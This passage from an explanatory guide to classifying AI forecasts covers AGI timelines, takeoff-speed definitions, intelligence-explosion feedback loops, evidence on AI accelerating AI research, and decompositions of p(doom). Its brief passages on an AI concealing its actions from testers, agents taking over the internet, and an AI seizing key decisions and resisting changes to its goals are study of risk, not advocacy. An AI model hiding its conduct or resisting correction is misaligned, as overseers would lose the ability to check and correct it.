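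The forecasting site Metaculus comes closer to isolating the effect of the threshold, because its users forecast two versions of AGI. In July 2026 about 1,800 of them put "weakly general AI" in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Many of the same people presumably answered both questions, so most of the four-year gap must come from the definitions. Even the second definition may describe something less than most people mean by AGI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* objects that it requires skill in robotics, which most remote jobs don't need, but doesn't require long-term planning or original scientific insight. A machine could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

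| Forecasters | Threshold | Date of forecast | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, if AI advances as fast as is feasible |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts | HLMI | December 2024 | 2042 |
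| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, by agreement of the panel | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Machines able to do every occupation | December 2024 | 2098 |

### When a date depends on an "if"

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 is a conditional median. It is easy to read it as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not, but that year is later. The chance of AGI by a given year is the chance that it comes at all, multiplied by the chance that it comes by that year if it does:

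P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. If the chance of that is 80 percent, the unconditional chances are only about 20, 40 and 60 percent. The unconditional chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, which puts the unconditional median at about 2057.

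The mistake is worse when the chance of AGI is small. Suppose a skeptic gives AGI a 10 percent chance of ever arriving, but thinks that if it does, it will probably come from the present boom, with a conditional median of 2035. The skeptic therefore gives it a 5 percent chance of arriving by 2035. A believer gives it a 90 percent chance of ever arriving and a conditional median of 2045. Someone who records only the years will wrongly conclude that the skeptic expects AGI ten years before the believer does. Anyone who gives AGI less than a 50 percent chance of ever arriving has no unconditional median.

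This multiplication is exact for one person but only approximate for a panel, because the median of the products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose three panelists give AGI before 2100 chances of 40, 80 and 95 percent and, if it comes by then, chances of 50, 30 and 90 percent, respectively, of coming by 2050. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, as in the real panel, and their product is 40 percent. But the panelists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 20, 24 and 86 percent, with a median of 24. If the conditional answers were instead 30, 90 and 50 percent, their median would still be 50, but the panelists' own chances would be 12, 72 and 48 percent, with a median of 48. A classifier should therefore multiply each person's answers before taking the median. If the individual answers are unavailable, the classifier should record the 80 percent chance and the 2050 date separately and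 mark the 40 percent as approximate.

Survey dates also depend on how questions are framed and how answers are analysed. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of being reached, and others for the probability that it will be reached by a given year. Sarma and colleagues report that such differences in framing can move a date by ten to fifteen years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgment. A difference of a few years between two surveys may therefore mean very little.

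Some forecasts are conditional on what people decide to do. Lifland and colleagues give dates that assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Someone could accept those dates and still expect the automated coder much later, because governments or companies might slow development. If a threshold has a 60 percent chance of being reached by the end of 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25 percent chance of a slowdown that would prevent this, the overall chance is 45 percent. The record needs to include the condition, especially when the forecaster is campaigning for a slowdown.

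### Capability, automation and economic change

Most predicted dates for AGI are about what AI will be able to do. How much work AI actually does and how much the economy changes as a result are separate questions with their own dates. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures AI capability using more than 60,000 judgments by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 text-based work tasks. In mid-2024, models succeeded at about 60 percent of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was over 70 percent, and if the trend continues it will be 88 to 97 percent for most text-based tasks by 2030. Success here means minimally sufficient quality, and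 an employer may want more. If a job consists of five tasks in a row and AI has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one right, it gets the whole job right only 59 percent of the time, so somebody still has to check the work.

Automation has gone furthest at the AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses a scale of six levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Anthropic estimates that over 90 percent of its AI research and development is at the fourth level, "AI collaborates", or higher. It also reported in November 2026 that its Claude models wrote more than 90 percent of the code it merged. Engineers don't become ten times as productive when AI writes nine-tenths of their code, because they still have to decide what to build and check that it works. Kokotajlo's estimate of the speedup in August was only twofold. A classifier should record which of these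 measures a writer means by saying that AI has automated coding.

Progress at AI companies is also only weak evidence that other workplaces will soon follow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives several reasons why AI research may be automated before most other work. The research is digital, and success is often easy to measure. AI companies already have the data and expertise on their own workflows, and a company that automates its research gains a large advantage over its rivals. Few of these conditions hold at a hospital or a law firm.

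A person can therefore consistently expect AGI early and a changed economy late. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* forecasts the two separately. Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He then defines a "diffusion gap" as the time from AGI until AI actually does half of those jobs, and gives it a 25 percent chance of being under three years and a 50 percent chance of being under ten. Adding the medians puts the automation of half of knowledge work at about 2044. This is only a rough estimate, because medians don't add exactly and whatever made AGI arrive early might also make it spread quickly.

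Such a machine could go unused for ten years for several reasons. A company might first hold back the release for legal or strategic reasons. Regulators may then restrict what the machine can do, and each employer has to fit it into its own work and teach it things that nobody has written down. Good benchmark scores may also not lead to higher productivity. Alexander notes that personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs. Sarma and colleagues report that industry-wide productivity gains in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. New technology of this kind can even reduce output for a while, as firms spend money on reorganizing.

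There are good replies to these arguments. Factories had to buy and install electric motors, whereas a company can send new software to millions of customers in a day, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. AI has so far spread faster than the personal computer did, which is why Alexander's median gap is ten years rather than twenty. The strongest reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own deployment, though it could help less with legal obstacles than with technical ones.

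Large effects on society can also come before AGI. On average, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 70 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be at least comparable to electricity's. Yet their answers about AGI imply only about a 20 percent chance of it by 2039. Many of them must expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did without first meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

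Economic statistics are also a poor guide to when AI becomes dangerous. By 1700 European powers ruled much of the Americas, although growth in world output had barely accelerated. A system that could break into computer networks or help design a pathogen might likewise be dangerous long before it visibly affected growth. A classifier should record separate dates for capability, automation and economic change, and leave blank any that the writer doesn't give.

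### Positions that move

An undated entry is almost useless because forecasts change quickly. AI Impacts' 50 percent date for HLMI was 2061 in its 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, according to Portfolio. The time remaining until that date therefore shrank from 45 years to 18, although critics of AI forecasting sometimes say that AGI is always about 20 years away. Sarma and colleagues cite limited evidence of such a pattern in older predictions.

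Dates also let others check the forecasts. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had been much too slow, experts somewhat too slow, and the heads of AI companies slightly too fast. This is a reason to suspect that panel dates are too late, though forecasting next year's models well does not guarantee forecasting 2050 well.

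When a position moves, the classifier should check whether the forecast or the definition changed. Both changed at the AI Futures Project in the autumn of 2026. In August, its headline dates were for the automated coder. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, said in their title that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". Their headline forecast was now for a *superhuman AI researcher*, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All the forecasters thought this would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI down substantially.

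Kokotajlo's headline date hardly changed, from November 2027 in his August forecast to some time in 2027 in his November forecast, but the new date is for a much harder threshold, the superhuman AI researcher. In August he had given that threshold a 50 percent chance of being reached before 2029, so his median for it moved earlier by roughly a year or more. Lifland's headline date moved from January 2030 to 2027, which understates the change because the 2030 date was for an easier achievement.

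The main cause was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August model had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 percent. Changing one's mind after such a surprise is reasonable, but the estimate concerned a single company, and METR said that an overall speedup of anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise it. The forecasters got dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, depending on the method, and warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors.

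Kokotajlo therefore needs two entries for the superhuman AI researcher, dated August and November, with the METR report noted as the reason for the change. His August date for the automated coder belongs on a separate line. The November entry should also include the slowdown condition, since the same post calls for an industry-wide pause.

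## Recording how fast and how smoothly the change is expected to come

The next entry is the writer's view of takeoff. Writers call a takeoff fast or slow, hard or soft, and they have used these words to answer at least four different questions:

- How long will it take by the clock?
- Will progress jump above its earlier trend?
- How quickly will the world economy grow along the way?
- Will one project pull far ahead of the others?

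Views on speed and smoothness can be combined in almost any way. Kurzweil, for example, puts himself in the "slow school" and expects no jump, but few people would call the pace he expects slow. He expects people to become a million times more intelligent in the sixteen years after AGI, which is about twenty doublings, or one every ten months.

### One project or many

The best-known argument about takeoff was largely about whether one project would pull ahead. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", or "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him explaining that "fast" meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. He expected recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop behind an intelligence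 explosion, to make the AI far smarter than anything else around. It would then quickly produce technology that would take humans decades to develop.

Hanson mainly objected to the word "local". Hanson and Yudkowsky's book of the debate opens with Hanson's example of UberTool, an imaginary company whose tools all help to improve one another and whose founders expect it to outgrow the rest of the economy. Hanson compared it to the work of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who tried to use computers to build better tools for building tools. Engelbart's group invented the mouse but never outgrew the rest of the economy. Most innovators depend heavily on what other people have made, and others soon copy their work, so Hanson expected many projects to advance together.

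Astral Codex Ten describes Hanson's view as a gradual revolution in which each invention makes the next one possible over decades, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads. But Hanson also thought AI could make the world economy double in months. By his figures, output doubled 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and 144 times as fast under industry as under farming. Another speedup of that size would cut the industrial doubling time from 6.3 years to between 9 and 16 days.

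Yudkowsky expected a local takeoff and Hanson a global one, so recording them as "fast" and "slow" would miss their main disagreement. This difference affects what anyone should do. A government, for example, would have to worry about one laboratory in a local takeoff but a whole economy in a global one.

A classifier should also note which kind of global takeoff a writer has in mind. Many AI systems might grow together without getting in each other's way, and most people might benefit. Or the systems might compete for the same resources, which could speed up their improvement. The systems that survived would then be the ones whose goals helped them win, and people might not like those goals.

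Local and global are also the ends of a scale, which runs from a single system improving itself with little outside help to the entire world working to improve a system. The engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to come as a collection of services, each better at its own task than any general system. He thinks technology already improves itself, because people use it to make better technology.

### Time by the clock and jumps in the trend

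Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined takeoff speed by how long an AI takes to go from roughly human-level intelligence to vastly more than humanity's combined intelligence. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, gives Bostrom's categories as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. A takeoff of three weeks, which Yudkowsky would have called fast, falls between the moderate and fast categories.

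Bostrom chose these lengths based on how much time each would leave governments and researchers to respond. In a fast takeoff, the leading project would probably finish before anyone else could react, so a fast takeoff would also tend to be local. That link is a prediction, so a classifier should still record speed and locality separately.

It is hard to say what starting point Bostrom's measure should use. AI is already better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so there may never be a day when a system is "roughly human-level". Tobias Baumann, a researcher on the long-term future, suggested measuring how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of the world's economic activity rises. He also pointed out that how quickly institutions can adapt matters as well as the number of years. Two years might be enough for a company to adapt but much too short for a parliament.

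Clock time also doesn't show whether progress was smooth. Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, measures a jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the previous rate. If a test score has been rising by 2 points a year and a new system beats the old record by 20, that is a ten-year discontinuity, about the size AI Impacts counts as substantial. If performance has instead been doubling every two years, an eightfold improvement is three doublings, or a six-year discontinuity.

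By this measure, change can be both continuous and extremely fast. If an ability has doubled every month for years and keeps doing so, it becomes 4,096 times greater each year without any discontinuity. A continuous takeoff gives people a trend to watch, but it may still leave them little time.

The measure requires judgment about which trend to extend. Someone who knew only the eighteenth century's rate of progress would have greatly underestimated the nineteenth's. Whether the Industrial Revolution counts as a discontinuity depends on whether one extends the trend of the previous century or a longer trend of accelerating growth. The result also depends on which ability is measured. Yudkowsky noted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, contained little new technology but broke the trend in how well computers played Go. A classifier should therefore record which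 ability a writer expects to jump.

### Doublings of world output

In 2018, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. This rule doesn't require anyone to decide when AI reaches human level. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano also expected output to double in eight years (about 9 percent a year) before it doubled in two (about 41 percent a year).

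The idea comes from economic history. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano listed how long each doubling of world output had taken since the year 0. The first eight took roughly 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, and later doublings took at least 20. No doubling on the list took more than three times as long as the next, so the ratio never reached four.

Kokotajlo applied Christiano's rule to history by checking whether output had ever doubled in some number of years before it had doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Estimates of output that long ago are largely guesswork. The Industrial Revolution counts as slow under the rule, and a fast takeoff would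 have no precedent in the last 5,000 years.

The rule gives surprising results when AI output grows very quickly from a small base. Suppose human workers produce 100 units a year, AI output triples every year, and total output is the sum of the two.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101 |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 104 |
| 2 | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| 3 | 100 | 33 | 133 |
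| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Total output reaches 200 after four years, which is only 1.98 times the unrounded starting total, and then doubles in the fifth year. If human output also grew by 0.6 percent a year, total output would double within the first four years, and the takeoff would count as slow. Someone living through it might not call it slow, because growth is only about 2 percent in the first year and AI is a minor part of the economy until the fourth.

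Changing AI's growth rate can change whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast. If AI's output multiplies by 2.5 each year, total output is 300 when the first one-year doubling begins, up from about 105 four years earlier, so the takeoff is clearly slow. If AI's output multiplies by 4 each year, total output is 150 at that point, up from about 100 four years earlier, so the takeoff is fast. AI's output grows as a smooth exponential in both cases. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes the same point, that steady technical progress could have little effect on the economy until AI was about to transform it.

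Christiano replied that human and AI work won't simply add together. If people and machines are more productive together than apart, AI will raise output earlier, while it still needs human help, and the takeoff will be slower. Others doubt that this will last, because a machine that has to wait for a person can work no faster than that person. Christiano thought AI's output was probably more than tripling each year. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50, but nearly all of that was for futures close to the boundary between fast and slow. He gave less than 10 percent to a sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky expected.

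Matthew Barnett, who collected about a dozen definitions of takeoff in 2020, noticed that the rule didn't cover the possibility that output never doubles in a single year. He called this "no takeoff" and suggested that it meant growth never exceeding roughly 30 percent in a year. By that definition, someone who expects AI to raise growth from 3 to 10 percent expects no takeoff, although output would double about every seven years. The label also leaves open whether people will build superintelligence, which might have little effect on measured output or might kill everyone before its effect could be measured.

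The same takeoff can be slow by Christiano's rule and fast by Bostrom's. Suppose specialized AI tools, none of them close to human level in general, raise world output by 19 percent a year from 2030, so that it has doubled by 2034. Then a laboratory builds a system that reaches human level in general, the system improves itself to superintelligence in two days, and output doubles again within a year. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's rule because a four-year doubling came before the one-year doubling, and fast by Bostrom's because the step from human level to superintelligence took two days.

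A takeoff can also be slow by Bostrom's definition and fast by Christiano's. AI might reach human level in 2030 and take thirty years to become superintelligent, while governments keep it out of most jobs and output grows by 3 percent a year. If governments then lifted the ban, output might double in a year.

### How "slow" came to mean "sooner"

Christiano's argument was about what happens before superintelligence, and he noted that "slow" did not mean "late". If superintelligence arrives in 2040, a slow takeoff means that weaker systems will already have transformed the world by 2037, while a fast takeoff means that 2037 may look much like today. AI therefore has larger effects sooner in a slower takeoff. Christiano expected a change like the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about 150 years, this change would take between 18 months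 and 15 years.

Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous in a 2021 reply to Christiano. It assumes that superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, but people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later. One person might expect a transformed economy in 2037 and superintelligence in 2040, while another might expect little to change until 2032 and superintelligence a week later. In that case, the person who expects a fast takeoff expects large effects five years sooner. Each man was right about his own comparison, because Christiano measured backward from superintelligence and Yudkowsky measured forward from the present.

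The main disagreement was about how much a weaker AI can do. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that will have almost as large an effect. He thought most technologies had worked this way, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Yudkowsky accepted that there would be a slightly worse AI but denied that its effect would be almost as large. The Wright brothers' earlier machines were gliders, not slower versions of their powered airplane. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing has reason to behave well, since somebody would probably catch it if it misbehaved. An AI that can hide everything has no such reason, so a small improvement in concealment could cause a very large change in behavior.

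Yudkowsky's favorite evidence was evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have built nothing like our civilization, so a modest change to a brain can apparently produce an enormous change in what a species achieves. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas companies will be trying to make AI useful, and people usually improve things steadily when they try to. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution selected for, the human brain still proves that a small change to some designs brings very broad abilities.

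Christiano's answer seems right about abilities that companies sell, since companies will keep improving them and customers will pay for each improvement. It gives less reason to expect smooth progress in abilities nobody is trying to improve, such as deceiving the people who test the system. A classifier may need separate entries for the two kinds of ability.

Yudkowsky also expected the world economy to look quite ordinary until the end. In his main scenario, it grows about 5 percent a year until everyone dies. Output never doubles in a year, so Christiano's rule doesn't apply to the case that worries Yudkowsky most.

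Kokotajlo made a more general case against using economic growth in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He argued that what matters is the point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the danger, and that this point could come years before growth speeds up. He would rather ask what the period before it will be like: whether small accidents will warn people of larger ones, whether people will take the risk seriously, how much AI systems will differ from each other, how many groups will hold power, and how strange the world will have become.

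Output is also an imperfect measure of progress. Suppose people always consume two goods in equal amounts, each good takes half of the economy's resources, and AI cuts the resources needed to produce one of them by a factor of ten. The economy can then produce 1.82 times as much of both. If AI cuts them by a factor of ten thousand instead, the figure is still slightly less than 2, so a thousandfold difference in technology would barely show up in the statistics. Christiano wasn't persuaded to give up his measure, because he thought companies would be able to develop and sell AI products much faster than earlier products, so that AI would speed up growth in the months or years before much better systems arrived.

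A person's stated probability can change with the definition used, even if their view of the future stays the same. When several people in this debate compared estimates, Kokotajlo gave 70 percent to a hard takeoff in the intuitive sense, but said he would give about 85 percent to a fast takeoff if they were defining it by doublings of world output.

In 2024 a LessWrong contributor asked people to stop using "slow" for a takeoff that might come sooner than a "fast" one, because policymakers who heard the word would think they had more time. The contributor proposed "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard", and guessed that smooth takeoffs would come sooner on average because AI would start helping to build AI earlier. Commenters replied that "smooth" also sounds reassuring, although a smooth takeoff could be over before most people noticed it. Others thought that no pair of words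 could describe takeoffs adequately. One suggested giving the years between several milestones, such as 4, 2 and 0.1 for a takeoff that speeds up sharply at the end.

The classifier should record the starting point of the change, the end point and the time between them, in the writer's own terms. Separate lines should cover whether the writer expects a jump, and in what, as well as economic growth and the number of projects involved. If a writer says only "fast takeoff", the classifier should copy the phrase and leave the lines blank.

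### Three kinds of intelligence explosion

Writers who expect an intelligence explosion may also disagree about what AI will improve. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops: AI might write better software for training and running AI, design better chips, and, with the help of robots, build more chips and the factories that make them. They expect AI to automate the loops in that order, with factories last because robots have been slow to learn the physical skills.

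The loops run at different speeds. Training a new model takes about three months, getting a better chip design into large-scale production takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. An explosion in software alone could therefore be very sudden. If software weren't enough, AI might still set off an explosion by improving chip design as well, or by taking over the entire process, which Davidson and colleagues call a full-stack explosion. They expect either of these explosions to be less sudden.

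Progress speeds up if doubling a loop's input more than doubles its output, because the next doubling then has more than twice the resources behind it and takes less time. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling research effort yields about 1.2 doublings of software efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. For chips, the figure is about five doublings of computing per dollar, but it counts all inputs to chip research, not just thinking. Setting aside regulation and other human obstacles, they put the chance of accelerating progress at about 50 percent for software alone, 75 percent for software and chip design together, and 90 percent for the full stack.

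They also estimated how far each loop could go before reaching physical limits. Software could make the computing available to AI about 10¹³ times more effective, chip design could add a factor of 10⁶, and chip production on Earth another 10⁵. A jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has taken about a thousandfold improvement, so software alone would allow about four more. These numbers are very uncertain, but they show that an explosion could be fast and still stop well short of unlimited intelligence.

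A classifier should record which loops a writer relies on, because this affects who gains power. A software explosion would probably happen in the United States and favor whoever owned the best algorithms and the most chips. An explosion that needed better chips would also give power to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which have essential parts of the chip industry. A full-stack explosion would favor countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. A writer could therefore expect a local takeoff if software is enough and a global one if it isn't.

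MacAskill's part in this work also shows why entries need dates. Barnett's 2020 list had named him as a notable skeptic of takeoff.

Rapid economic growth also doesn't require an intelligence explosion. According to the description of the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), Ege Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible, but still expected the economy to double every year or two through more hardware and many complementary inventions. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a model where better technology helps several fields of research at once and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation where AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other fields, growth became infinite within six years. This is a result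 about the model's equations, which require each stage of the process to keep up.

### Whether AI research is already speeding itself up

By late 2026, how fast and how smoothly the change would come was partly a question of measurement. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic on the assessment that led the AI Futures Project to revise its forecasts. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress in the next year, but it warned that AI couldn't yet make very large contributions to the essential stages of training without human help.

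METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but others soon reported the share differently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reported that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, raised this to almost all of it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointed out that Anthropic had commissioned the report and had removed from the public version the evidence METR found most useful for the 80 percent estimate. Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Outsiders can't check the estimate without the removed evidence, so it deserves little weight. The 1.9 figure is more reliable because it comes from test results, though some of those were for unreleased models.

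If the 1.9 figure is correct, AI may be speeding up research work by more than that. Linch argues that progress also depends on computing and data, which AI assistants don't directly supply, and that researchers find the easiest ideas first. If the rate of progress grew with the square root of research work when computing is fixed, AI would have to quadruple the work to double the rate. The square root is only an illustration, but a similar relationship would explain why researchers can report large gains while the models improve more modestly.

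OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concluded that humans were still central to the work. OpenAI was measuring its own work, and Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, complain that no company reports systematically on how much of its progress comes from AI's ideas. They also found no publicly known system that sets its own research agenda.

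Whether this is recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR (2026), found that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research, some for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only for AI that improves itself with no human help. It has clearly begun by the loosest definition but clearly not by the strictest, so two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether it has begun.

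Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining. That means progress would keep speeding up even if the company stopped adding researchers and computing. In their model it happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on capability) > 1

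Each quantity is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. The return to research is about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5, on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The effect of capability on research effort must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

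The actual gain was probably smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. If AI had since made research four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain would be about 9 percent per point and the product about 0.6. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold, and even the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the gain per point seems to be growing, so an average over the whole period may understate the current value. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

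METR's later finding doesn't settle this, because progress can become faster without continuing to accelerate. If AI doubled a laboratory's research effort once and then stopped getting more useful, progress would speed up and then slow down again as ideas became harder to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a number much like Yudkowsky's *k*. This number can rise above 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid while it is below 1.

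The acceleration could run out in several ways. AI might improve only the parts of training where results are easy to check. If two processes each use half of the computing and AI nearly eliminates what one of them needs, the total falls only by half, and further progress depends on the other process. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that this kind of friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and computing produces more repetition and waste. He still expects enormous social changes within a few years. The METR researchers thought that none of the arguments for a bottleneck was overwhelming, and the later assessment of Anthropic gives some further reason to doubt that one is close.

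This evidence is much more relevant to some definitions of takeoff than to others, and most relevant to continuity. Thirteen months at 1.9 times the old rate amounts to about 25 months of progress, which puts Anthropic about a year ahead of its earlier trend. Progress did accelerate, but the gain is far smaller than a ten-year jump and built up gradually over the year. The evidence counts against the view that AI would contribute nothing to AI research until just before a sudden leap, and it fits Christiano's expectation that weaker AI would already be useful for building stronger AI.

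We can infer much less from it about calendar time, because Bostrom's takeoff begins when AI reaches human level, and METR didn't find that AI could do the essential research alone. We can infer almost nothing from it about economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI progress could accelerate in the narrow skills needed to improve algorithms without accelerating in the broader skills that raise output.

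A study of one company can't show whether one project will pull ahead, and OpenAI also reports rapidly improving research agents. One hint is that Anthropic removed evidence that, according to Salvaggio's account of the stated reason, might help other companies develop similar techniques. If rivals can copy the techniques that easily, Hanson was right to expect ideas to spread, but a company that keeps them secret could get further ahead than he expected.

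## Recording whether the outcome is expected to be good, and what should be done

Calling a futurist an optimist or a pessimist merges four questions: how likely a bad outcome is, which outcomes count as bad, how far people can change the odds, and which policy the futurist favors. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He also worries that in six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could take over the entire internet, and he asks the industry to slow down. Neither label would lead a reader to expect him both to run an AI company and to ask for a slowdown.

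In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that a person can believe the risk of extinction is considerable and still be optimistic about overcoming it, although many people assume that an optimist must think the danger is small. He compares people who deny the risk to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong.

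### What p(doom) leaves out

The usual measure of whether someone expects a good outcome is p(doom), their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists estimates from 0 percent, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100 percent, by Yudkowsky.

These estimates don't all describe the same event. Growiec and Prettner note that people usually use "doom" to mean extinction within this century, but their own definition includes a future in which people survive and permanently lose power. They also cite the philosopher Toby Ord as giving extinction by 2100 a one-in-six chance, but his figure is for existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. On Metaculus, the average forecast for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5 percent in March 2026, with AI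 accounting for about 3 percentage points. Metaculus users have a reason to answer low, since they couldn't collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

Two people can give the same p(doom) for different reasons, even when they mean the same event. For example, one person might give transformative AI a 20 percent chance of arriving this century and a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe if it does, which makes their p(doom) 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Another might think its arrival is 90 percent likely but give catastrophe only an 11 percent chance if it comes, which also makes their p(doom) about 10 percent (0.9 × 0.11). If a laboratory built transformative AI tomorrow, the first person's p(doom) would rise to 50 percent, while the second person's would rise only to 11 percent.

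Growiec and Prettner divide the path to catastrophe into four steps, each with its own probability:

- *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- *p*₂ is the chance that, if it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
- *p*₃ is the chance that, if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing.
- *p*₄ is the chance that, if its goals are good at first, it fails to correct them when circumstances change.

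The last step allows for a slow disaster. An AI might pursue economic growth on our behalf, discover decades later that the growth is poisoning us, and resist any change to its goal. Adding this path to the more familiar one gives

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

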